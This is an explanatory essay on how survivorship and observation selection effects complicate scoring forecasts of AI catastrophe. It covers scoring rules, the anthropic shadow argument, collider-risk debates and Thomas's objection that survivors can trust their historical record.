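# Survivorship and observation selection effects in judging AI catastrophe forecasts

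## What a track record is, and which outcomes never enter it

A forecast of AI catastrophe is a probability that AI will, by some date, kill everyone, kill a large share of humanity, or take control of the future out of human hands. Researchers, company heads and organized panels publish such forecasts, often called p(doom), and their estimates differ widely. When forecasters disagree about elections or inflation, people usually decide whom to believe by comparing track records, which show how each forecaster's past predictions matched what happened. This method fails for extinction because nobody would be left afterward to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

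Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction from AI by 2036 a probability of 10% and another gives it 0.1%. Anyone who compares their forecasts, at any date, will do so in a world where that extinction has not happened. This is true whether the better estimate was 0.1%, 10% or 90%.

Real forecasters disagree on this scale. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post in which Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation message had drawn more than 110 million views, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026). A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies, had asked its standing panel of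 AI experts about a broader event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The panel gave it a 2% chance by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Extinction would also kill more than a tenth of humanity, so nobody can consistently give extinction the higher probability. Yet the panel gave the broader event, over a window more than twice as long, about a fifth of the probability Hubinger gave extinction.

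Some people who estimate the risk put little faith in their numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern neural networks, puts it at 10% to 20%. But he told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

### From a forecast to a score

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of modern forecasting research, noticed early on that expert predictions are often too vague for anyone to hold the expert to account. According to Harford, Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then wait. The result is a probability forecast, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event and sets a date by which it will be clear whether the event happened. "The incumbent has a 70% chance of winning in November" is a probability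 forecast, but "The economy may be heading for trouble" is not, because it gives no probability, deadline or measure of trouble.

A track record matters most when a forecaster has little else to show. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might persuade a skeptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the rate of asteroid impacts larger than any that people have observed, using data on thousands of small impacts and a physical model of how impact frequency varies with size. A forecaster with neither suitable past cases nor a trustworthy model can still point to earlier successful forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction forecasts lack both kinds of support, so forecasters would have to rely on their track record alone, which they do not think is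 enough.

A good track record shows, among other things, calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of a ceasefire at 17%. The number is useful because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17% of them happened. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, and a single forecast cannot be well or badly calibrated.

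Calibration is also a weak credential when it stands alone. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, somebody who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone wondering about an umbrella. Forecasting researchers therefore use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Two are common. With *p* for the stated probability of the event, and *o* equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier score is

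(*p* − *o*)²

and the logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is

−ln(*p*) if the event happens, −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not.

A lower score is better on both measures, though some forecasting sites reverse the sign of the logarithmic score so that higher is better. Suppose Ruth gives the incumbent a 70% chance of winning an election and Omar gives 90%.

| Result and rule | Ruth (70%) | Omar (90%) |
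|---|---|---|
| Incumbent wins, Brier | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Incumbent wins, logarithmic | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Incumbent loses, Brier | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Incumbent loses, logarithmic | 1.20 | 2.30 |

Omar's extra confidence leads to a better score if the incumbent wins and a worse one if the incumbent loses. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most at the extremes. If a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite. That penalty can't deter a forecaster from giving 0% to extinction, because nobody would be left to impose it.

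Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their true probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If Ruth really believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, the score Ruth should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows as the two move apart. If Ruth believes 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%. Other plausible formulas can reward exaggeration. If the score were the distance between *p* and the outcome, Ruth would expect 0.42 from the honest report and 0.30 from claiming certainty. The calculation assumes that somebody will record the outcome, whichever one occurs.

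The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, and it measures how far the evidence should move someone deciding between them. We can treat Ruth's and Omar's forecasts as rival hypotheses about the election. Ruth gave the incumbent a 30% chance of losing and Omar gave 10%, so a loss favors Ruth's forecast by 3 to 1. Someone who began with equal trust in the two forecasts should then favor Ruth's at those odds. A win favors Omar's by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. The logarithmic score gives the same information in another form, because the gap between the two penalties after a loss, 2.30 − 1.20, is the natural logarithm of 3.

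The same calculation applies to the two extinction forecasts. Extinction by the deadline would favor the 10% forecast over the 0.1% forecast by 100 to 1. Survival past the deadline, taken at face value, favors the 0.1% forecast by 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11 to 1. Since no one would be left to observe extinction, readers can only ever see the weaker evidence.

### Extinction, mass death and loss of control

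Arguments about p(doom) often conflate several outcomes. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Even specialists can conflate these outcomes, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it cited that interview and reported a 25% chance of human extinction. The difference matters for track records because survivors of a very bad outcome could mark the forecast "yes".

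Human extinction is the clearest case of an outcome that never enters a track record, because it would leave nobody to score the forecast. On the forecasting site Metaculus, jzima (2017) opened a question about human extinction by 2100. The forecast there has stood at 1%, and the question is scheduled to resolve on January 2, 2100. If staff are alive to score it then, they will resolve it "no". The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants, counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 living people as extinction, according to Hadshar. A few thousand people could in theory survive a "yes" under that definition, though they probably wouldn't be scoring forecasts. AI systems might also keep records after the last human died, but no person would learn anything from them.

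A catastrophe short of extinction could leave people able to check the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* says that its expert panel, in May and June 2026, set the threshold at the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, within that period. That means something like 800 million deaths, and it could leave billions of survivors. It is less certain that they would check the forecast. The institute, its servers and its staff would have to survive, along with enough public order for anyone to care about old predictions. Scorers would also have to agree that AI was the cause, which might be difficult after, say, a war in which both sides relied on automated weapons. The closer the death toll comes to everyone, the less likely it is that anyone records a score, so the selection effect strengthens gradually well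 before extinction.

Permanent loss of human control raises another difficulty, because many people might survive it and still be unable to settle whether the forecast was right. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, warned that month of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano distinguishes this from mass death, and Axios quotes him as saying that if people permanently lose control of a superintelligent system, "then most people could die". A survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology also had separate questions on the two. In that survey, 33% of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, and 40%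 gave a chance of five percent or more to a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths.

Survivors could record that they had lost control by a given date, but not that the loss was permanent, because no date is late enough to rule out a recovery. If the loss were gradual, they might disagree about whether it had happened at all. People who no longer control their institutions may also have no say in how forecasts are scored. The question can therefore be scored only in part, and only by people who are still free to investigate and publish.

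Forecasts of smaller harms have none of these problems. The same panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) said 70%. People will almost certainly be around to score those forecasts. Harford suggests that people might well learn something about larger risks from smaller losses like these, and much of the case for judging catastrophe forecasters by their records depends on how far that is true.

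### The bombers that came back

Extinction outcomes are missing from track records because nobody would be left to record them, and this distorts the record more than random gaps would. The standard example of this kind of loss comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a statistician working with a research group at Columbia University, studied how vulnerable different parts of a bomber were to enemy fire, using data from aircraft that had returned. In the popular version of the story, officers wanted to add armor where the returning bombers had the most holes, and Wald advised putting it where they had the fewest.

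Suppose enemy fire hits 100 bombers once each in the engine and another 100 once each in the fuselage. If 60 of the first group and 5 of the second crash, mechanics at the airfield will count 40 engine holes and 95 fuselage holes. The engine holes are scarcer because engine hits bring down more bombers. Mechanics who take the returning aircraft as typical of all that flew will wrongly conclude that the fuselage draws most of the fire and needs the armor.

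A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases people see have passed through a filter related to what they want to know. Survivorship bias is the mistake of treating the cases that came through a filter as typical of all that entered it, as the mechanics would. The selection effect is in the data whatever anyone concludes from it, but people can avoid the bias, as Wald did.

An observation selection effect is a selection effect in which the filter is the existence of someone to make the observation. Human survival is such a filter, and it is harder to correct for than the bomber losses Wald studied. The air force knew how many bombers had taken off, so it knew how many were missing, and the people counting them were in no danger from the guns. Nobody has a list of all the worlds that faced some danger, showing which survived, and anyone trying to correct the data can do so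 only if their own world survived.

Filters like these affect AI catastrophe forecasts at three points, and people often mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

One selection effect determines which forecasters the public hears. They are a small sample of the people who have a view, and they became prominent for reasons such as their choice of career, a correct call on some other subject, or an estimate striking enough to quote. This effect does not depend on human survival, and it would distort opinion about AI just as it distorts opinion about the stock market. It matters when deciding whom to listen to.

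Because forecasts can be scored only if people survive, a forecasting site can resolve an extinction question as "no" but never as "yes". Every published record on such questions is therefore one-sided, even if the people who keep it are honest. This is a problem because it affects what forecasters who want a good score or reputation have an incentive to say.

People who use their own history to judge how dangerous the world is also face a selection effect, because they can find only the catastrophes that left someone alive to look. This effect bears on what survivors should believe about risk, and it would matter even if nobody scored forecasters. Some philosophers call the missing catastrophes the anthropic shadow and hold that people who overlook them will underestimate risk. Others deny that the missing catastrophes should change anyone's estimate.

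## The anthropic shadow argument

Scientists often estimate the risk of a natural disaster by counting past ones. They date craters or layers of volcanic ash, work out how often events of each size have happened, and expect roughly the same frequency in future. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this method makes the deadliest disasters look rarer than they are.

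The argument starts from the fact that anyone counting past asteroid impacts must live on a planet where intelligent observers evolved. A large enough impact would have killed those observers' ancestors or left the planet unfit for intelligent life for millions of years. Planets with such an impact in their recent past therefore have fewer observers, and the observers who do exist find fewer large impacts in their own planet's history than planets in general have had.

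The argument also assumes that our ancestors' survival, which was necessary for us to be here, does not lower future risk. The chance that a large asteroid will hit Earth in the next million years, for example, depends on the asteroids. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who use the observed frequency as a forecast will underestimate the risk.

### A worked example

To measure the error, Ćirković and colleagues consider one possible catastrophe in a fixed stretch of the past. Let *P* be the probability that the catastrophe happens, and *Q* the probability that humans survive if it does. If it doesn't happen, they assume, humans are certain to be here today. Our existence then has two possible histories. Either there was no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − *P*, or there was one and our ancestors survived it, which has probability *PQ*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for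 revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the catastrophe happened, given that we exist:

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

"Anthropic Shadow" uses the example of a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, which some researchers think cut the human population to about 1,000 people around 74,000 years ago. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it, then out of 1,000 planets like Earth, eruptions would strike 500 and leave survivors on 50. The other 500 planets would escape. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past, even though the chance of an eruption was 50% on every planet.

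Ćirković and colleagues divide the true probability by the probability given survival, and call the result the overconfidence parameter:

*P* ÷ [*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)] = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

In the example, the ratio is 0.55/0.1, or 5.5. "Anthropic Shadow" interprets this as meaning that the actual probability of the eruption is 5.5 times our initial estimate.

The calculation gives only the chance that a survivor's history contains an eruption. The claim that survivors who trust the frequency they find will tend to forecast badly requires a further inference, which critics such as Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, reject.

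The overconfidence parameter depends on both probabilities, as these values from the formula show:

| Chance of the catastrophe | *Q* = 0.5 | *Q* = 0.1 | *Q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P* = 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| *P* = 0.1 | 1.9 | 9.1 | 90.1 |
| *P* = 0.01 | 1.99 | 9.91 | 99.01 |

The factor is larger for deadlier catastrophes and for rarer ones, where it comes close to 1/*Q*. As *Q* approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. If nobody could survive the event, every observer will find a history without it, whether its true probability was one in a million or nine in ten. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for such events "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". On their view, an infinite factor means only that we can't use a history without the event to tell a safe world from a dangerous one, and it does not make the event likely.

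They extend the model to a series of *N* possible disasters, each with probability *α* of happening and probability *β* of killing everyone if it does. The chance that observers exist and have exactly *k* disasters behind them is

[*N*! / (*k*!(*N* − *k*)!)] × *α*ᵏ(1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ(1 − *β*)ᵏ

Summing over every *k* gives (1 − *αβ*)ᴺ, the chance that anyone is left. If a planet faces the eruption risk above in each of four successive periods, that chance is about 9%. Planets would average two eruptions over that time if nothing interrupted the series, but planets with survivors average only 0.36. In the extended model, a survivor whose history contains no disasters (*k* = 0) learns nothing about how deadly they are, because *β* drops out of the formula. A history with several disasters is evidence that disasters of that kind usually leave survivors.

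### The crater record

Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the effect with impact craters. They first sketch a diagram of catastrophe severity against time. For each date, a sloping line marks the worst catastrophe compatible with observers existing now. The limit is higher in the distant past because life has had longer to recover. The region beyond the line is the anthropic shadow.

They then plot the size of known craters against their age, using the 2010 edition of the Earth Impact Database. The plot shows nearly no large, recent craters. The one clear exception is Chicxulub, the crater in Mexico left by the impact 65 million years ago that probably killed the dinosaurs. They argue that we could never find traces of a 100-kilometer asteroid that struck within the last million years, so not finding any does not show that the chance of such an impact is negligible.

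The plot fits the argument but is weak evidence for it. Very large impacts are so rare that a million-year period would probably contain none even if observers could have survived them. Ćirković and colleagues call the plot only a possible illustration. They add that astronomers now learn more about the danger by searching for asteroids near Earth than by dating craters.

The formula and the Toba example first appeared three years earlier, in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007). Ćirković was responding to scientists who think complex life is rare in the universe. They had argued that Earth was unusual in having enough catastrophes to make room for new species but not enough to end life. Ćirković replied that observers would find a history like that wherever they evolved, so Earth's record can't show how unusual the planet is.

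The 2007 paper also mentions that the bias could run in the opposite direction. If humans could evolve only because an impact wiped out the dinosaurs, observers like us will always find a major impact in their past, even if such impacts are rarer than Earth's history suggests. The formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes that humans would certainly exist if the catastrophe had not happened.

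### Events nobody could survive

The argument's most disputed application is to a danger from physics for which *Q* is zero. Empty space, which physicists call the vacuum, may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might push a small region into a lower state. The change would spread outward at close to the speed of light and destroy all ordinary matter in its path.

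In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a particle accelerator could set off this process, known as vacuum decay. Hut recounts in *Vacuum Stability* that they concluded there was no need to worry. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, had already collided many times at far higher energies in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us.

Physicists later used this reasoning to assess the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened in nature, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹. They divided the second number by the first and put the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. They thought it difficult to get an unequivocal bound on this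 danger from theory alone, so they relied on the fact that the natural collisions had done no harm.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that nobody could have observed any other outcome. They argued that survival does not even seem to rule out that vacuum decay typically sterilizes a region of space every 10,000 years and that Earth has been extremely lucky. Ćirković and colleagues later raised the same objection against Hut and Rees by name. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treat the gap as a demonstrated flaw in the safety case that RHIC had already relied on for five years of operation.

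Tegmark and Bostrom also looked for evidence that did not depend on human survival. Some physicists had worried that a collider might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into strange matter. If cosmic rays often did either, we should see the results elsewhere. Yet no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are older still. Humans could still have evolved on Earth if most of these objects had been destroyed.

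Vacuum decay escapes that check, because nobody could see it destroy another planet before it arrived here. For this case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation. Let *τ* be the average time between sterilizing events in a region of space. The chance that the region escapes until time *t* after the Big Bang is exp(−*t*/*τ*), which shrinks quickly if *τ* is small. If *f*(*t*) is the rate at which habitable planets form, then the formation dates that observers find for their own planets follow a curve proportional to

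*f*(*t*) × exp(−*t*/*τ*)

Frequent sterilization would mean that nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If *τ* were less than 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed that late. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore reject such values with 99.9% confidence, and values below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence. These percentages measure how unlikely Earth's late formation would be if sterilization were that frequent, not the probability that the bound is correct.

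This method doesn't require an estimate of how long intelligence takes to evolve, because a longer wait lowers the chance of survival by the same proportion on planets that formed early and late. But it works only for dangers that were already present before Earth formed. A danger that began with each planet's formation would remove early and late planets equally, so Earth's formation date couldn't be used to estimate how common it was.

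The result restores much of the original argument that colliders are safe. Ćirković and colleagues accept that accelerators produce far fewer risky collisions than nature does, but object that a small fraction of an unknown risk is still unknown. Tegmark and Bostrom put an upper limit on the natural risk of about one event per billion years. They combine this with the RHIC review's estimate that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, which puts the accelerator risk below 10⁻¹² a year. This bound is far weaker than the earlier one of 2 × 10⁻³⁶, but it does not treat our survival as evidence of safety.

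The dispute resumed over the Large Hadron Collider. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic-ray collisions on Earth had already amounted to about 100,000 of the collider's experimental programs, "and the planet still exists". Ćirković and colleagues called this a repeat of the earlier error. Their criticism is fair about Earth, and it applies fully to vacuum decay, where Ellis and colleagues cite the continued existence of the universe. But Ellis and colleagues also point to the survival of other stars, whose disappearance people on Earth could have noticed. These include white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough that they would have trapped any dangerous black holes.

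Physicists have since argued for safety from theory as well. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that setting off the decay would take roughly 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons. High-energy collisions are so unlikely to produce these bosons that the collisions add no special danger beyond that of spontaneous decay. If the theory is right, this conclusion holds without using our survival as evidence.

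Even a sound upper bound on a risk doesn't settle what level of risk is acceptable. Another group of physicists had put the chance of a strangelet disaster at RHIC below 2 in 100 million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this bound still allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and that a bound gives only the maximum risk, so the actual risk could be lower.

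### What 200,000 years of survival can show

The anthropic shadow could also affect estimates of the total natural risk of human extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, bound this risk using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction is a constant *μ* per year, the probability of surviving *t* years is exp(−*μt*). A species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years at a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, and about a one-in-ten chance at 1 in 87,000. They conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

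These bounds would be too low if humans had to survive a long time by luck before anyone could study their history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test for this by adding a step they call "observerhood", the point at which a species can collect and analyze data on its own survival, and recalculating the bounds using only histories in which humans reach that step.

In their simplest model, observerhood has the same chance of arising each year. Even if that chance is tiny, the bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The change is small because a high extinction rate would leave few species alive for long, so those that produced observers would mostly have done so early. If observerhood takes a million years on average and extinction comes after an average of 1,000, the species that reach observerhood will typically do so after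 only about 1,000 years, and their scientists will find a short history. Our own history is long, so a high extinction rate remains a poor explanation for it.

Of two other models, one makes observers more likely to appear as time passes, and the other requires several steps before they appear. Both give similar results unless early observers are almost impossible. The bias becomes severe if a species always needs a fixed period to produce observers. If that period were 200,000 years, every observer would find that their species had survived at least that long, whatever the extinction rate, and the calculation would put no limit on the risk.

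Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this fixed delay implausible. If the extinction rate averaged one per 10,000 years, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. They argue that anyone who accepts that much luck should not rule out that humans could have been lucky enough to develop science early. They also note that modern behavior, such as making art, spread through Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of it appear in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. If some groups could be that far ahead of others, the timetable was probably not fixed.

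Turchin objects in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) that qualified observers appeared only about 50 years ago. This does not defeat the argument, which requires only that observers could have appeared much earlier.

Other species are a further check, since their extinction would not have stopped humans from doing science. Fossil estimates of the mammal extinction rate run as high as 1.8 per million species-years, well within the bounds for *Homo sapiens*. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. There have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

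Supervolcanic eruptions may be only an apparent exception, because most of them may not threaten humanity with extinction. A 2018 estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years, which is within the loosest bound on extinction, 1 in 14,000 a year, but well above the bound of 1 in 87,000. Even the Toba eruption may be a poor example of an event that humans had only a 10% chance of surviving, although the formula does not depend on this example. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time.

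### Which hazards the argument covers

Ćirković and colleagues limit the anthropic shadow to hazards that meet three conditions. The hazard must have been capable of destroying our species or its ancestors, its frequency must be uncertain, and scientists must estimate that frequency largely from records on Earth. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares all meet these conditions to some degree.

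Evidence from beyond Earth weakens the effect. Astronomers can count stellar explosions in other galaxies, which have no bearing on whether humans evolved. They can also estimate the chance that a black hole will pass close to Earth from what they know about nearby stars, without using Earth's history. The Moon's craters erode much more slowly than Earth's, but they are of limited use for estimating asteroid risk because scientists can't date enough of them precisely and most of the large ones come from an unusual period about 4 billion years ago.

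Ćirković and colleagues say that it is generally difficult to learn about man-made hazards from deep history. They include AI among these hazards, along with nuclear war, biological accidents and nanotechnology. They make an exception for collider disasters, because cosmic rays may have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise exclude dangers that arise only with new technology.

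Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their bounds only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. They suspect that man-made risks are higher, and use the Cuban Missile Crisis to illustrate how they could be. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their loosest bound on the natural risk.

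Turchin tries to connect natural and man-made risk through what he calls "anthropic fragility". If Earth has avoided some overdue natural catastrophe by luck, a small human disturbance might be enough to set it off. His main worry is runaway global warming. The idea requires both that our history hides a high natural risk, which is disputed, and that humans disturb the particular process that is close to failing. It would not apply to an entirely new danger created by human technology. Earth's deep history contains no AI disasters and no long period of exposure to AI, so there is no past disaster rate to correct for survivorship.

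## Objections to the anthropic shadow, and what survives them

Thomas accepts the calculation in "Anthropic Shadow" but not the forecasting advice that Ćirković and colleagues drew from it. He argues that long survival is evidence of low risk, and that survivors who take this evidence into account can trust the frequency they observe.

### Why survivors can trust the record

Thomas uses a model much like the Toba example. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability *P*, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows *Q* and wants to estimate *P* from the number of eruptions in the geological record.

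The existence of Jack's generation suggests that *P* is low, because a high *P* would probably have ended life long ago. But planets where life survives tend to have had fewer eruptions than usual, so among survivors any given frequency of eruptions suggests a higher *P* than it otherwise would. Thomas claims that these two effects cancel out. If the record is long enough, Jack should become confident that *P* is close to the frequency he observes.

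The algebra starts from the formula that Ćirković and colleagues gave for a series of disasters. In Jack's terms, the chance of exactly *k* eruptions in *n* generations, none of them fatal, is

[*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *P*ᵏ(1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *Q*ᵏ

Everything before *Q*ᵏ is the chance of getting *k* heads in *n* flips of a coin that lands heads with probability *P*. *Q*ᵏ is the chance that life survived all *k* eruptions, and it does not contain *P*. Once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, the fact that none was fatal multiplies the likelihood of every value of *P* by the same amount, so it can't favor one value over another.

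Some numbers show how this works. Suppose that life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and that Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods. That is the frequency Ćirković and colleagues would expect survivors to find if the true chance were 1 in 2. Jack wants to know whether the chance on his planet is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Imagine 100,000 planets of each kind:

| | True chance 1 in 2 | True chance 1 in 11 |
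|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Planets with life after 11 periods | 139 | 39,103 |
| Share of these with exactly one past eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Planets with life and exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

Survival alone favors the lower chance by 281 to 1. Among surviving planets, a history with exactly one eruption favors the higher chance by about 4 to 1. Together, these favor the lower chance by 72 to 1, exactly as strongly as one head in 11 flips would favor the lower chance of heads for a coin.

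The factor of 5.5 in "Anthropic Shadow" is therefore correct for anyone who already knows the true chance and wants to predict what survivors will see. But survivors who don't know the chance should not multiply the frequency they find by 5.5. If Jack did, he would be assuming he lives on one of the 54 planets in the table, when he is far more likely to live on one of the 3,855.

Thomas calls this mistake a form of base-rate neglect. His standard example is a medical test that fewer than 1% of people with a disease pass. Passing is strong evidence of health, but someone who was almost certainly ill before the test can still be more likely ill than healthy after passing it. Similarly, among survivors, a record with one eruption is evidence for a high *P*, but their survival had already made a high *P* very unlikely.

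### From a coin to a volcano

A defender of the anthropic shadow could accept this arithmetic for coins but deny that it applies to Jack, who would not exist if an eruption had been fatal. Thomas answers by changing the coin case into the volcano case in small steps and asking which step could make a difference.

He begins with Jacob, who flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. After enough flips, Jacob should be confident that the chance of heads is close to the frequency he has seen.

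Now suppose Jacob has a dog, Gemma, who sometimes barks when the coin lands heads. Jacob knows how likely Gemma is to bark at each head, and this time she never barks. If he had not been watching the coin, her silence would suggest there had been few heads. But he has counted the heads, so her silence gives him no further information about the coin. Heads correspond to eruptions, and barks to fatal eruptions.

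Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies Earth and learns how often eruptions have happened there and that none was fatal. She would exist whatever had happened on Earth, so no possible history of Earth is hidden from her. Thomas argues that she should estimate the chance of an eruption just as Jacob estimates the chance of heads.

Jack's existence, unlike Jill's, depends on what happened on Earth, but the two can share almost all their evidence. Both can know the value of *Q*, the full history of Earth, and that Jack and Jill exist on their respective planets. The only difference is that each also knows which of the two they are. This would matter only if being Jack were more likely on some values of *P* than on others. But the shared evidence leaves the same two possibilities, being Jack or being Jill, whatever *P* is, and Thomas sees no reason for *P* to affect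 how likely each is. So if Jill should trust the record, Jack should too.

Someone might reply that Jack can know without looking that no eruption was fatal, while Jill has to find out. Thomas answers that Jack has to find out too. Jack needs to learn that he lives on Earth, and until he does, for all he knows, he could be Jill.

The argument also applies to eruptions that nobody could survive, for which Ćirković and colleagues thought the historical record worthless. Thomas compares Jack, whose record is bound to contain no such eruptions, to someone who has seen a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row and should be confident that the chance of heads is close to zero. The true chance is probably a little higher than the observed frequency, but only because the observed frequency is zero and no chance can be lower.

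Philip Trammell, an economist, made a similar point in an online discussion of Thomas's paper. If it has never rained somewhere, a forecaster who takes the past frequency as the chance of rain will estimate zero, which is too low. The forecaster should instead start with a reasonable estimate and lower it as the dry spell continues. Trammell thinks the insight behind the anthropic shadow is correct but does not depend on catastrophes killing observers.

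### Why the shadow seems convincing

Two analogies make the anthropic shadow attractive, but Thomas thinks both are misleading. In one, Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch gives her little or no evidence about smaller fish, because the net could not have held them. Similarly, it seems Jack's history can't give him evidence about fatal eruptions.

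But suppose Sarah knows that the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond. The large holes are then strong evidence that there are no small fish. She still could not have caught a small fish, so that inability alone can't explain why her evidence was weak in the original case. It was weak because the size of the holes had no connection to what lived in the pond. Jack's existence, however, is connected to the eruption rate, since a high rate would probably have prevented him from existing.

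In the other analogy, David finds ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but David can't conclude that the diet is good for the heart, because he went looking for people who had reached 100. If he had instead chosen ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet. The two groups could have identical medical histories, but only the second could have included someone who died young.

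Thomas makes the same criticism of earlier attempts to correct for the shadow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, and Tegmark and Bostrom, took the existence of observers as given when they estimated risk, although it is itself evidence that the risk is low. When Thomas includes that evidence, the correction for late observers in the human extinction study disappears, even if observers need a fixed 200,000 years to develop. In the vacuum decay study, the lower limit on the average time between disasters rises from 2.5 billion to 4.5 billion years at the same confidence level. On this view, Hut and Rees were right to count Earth's survival as evidence about colliders.

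Two years earlier, Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, described the same cancellation using a catastrophe that sometimes turns the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky tend to find too few catastrophes in their past, but the blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare. Crisford then asked whether defenders of the anthropic shadow could avoid this objection by treating their own existence as certain, on the grounds that nobody can observe their own absence.

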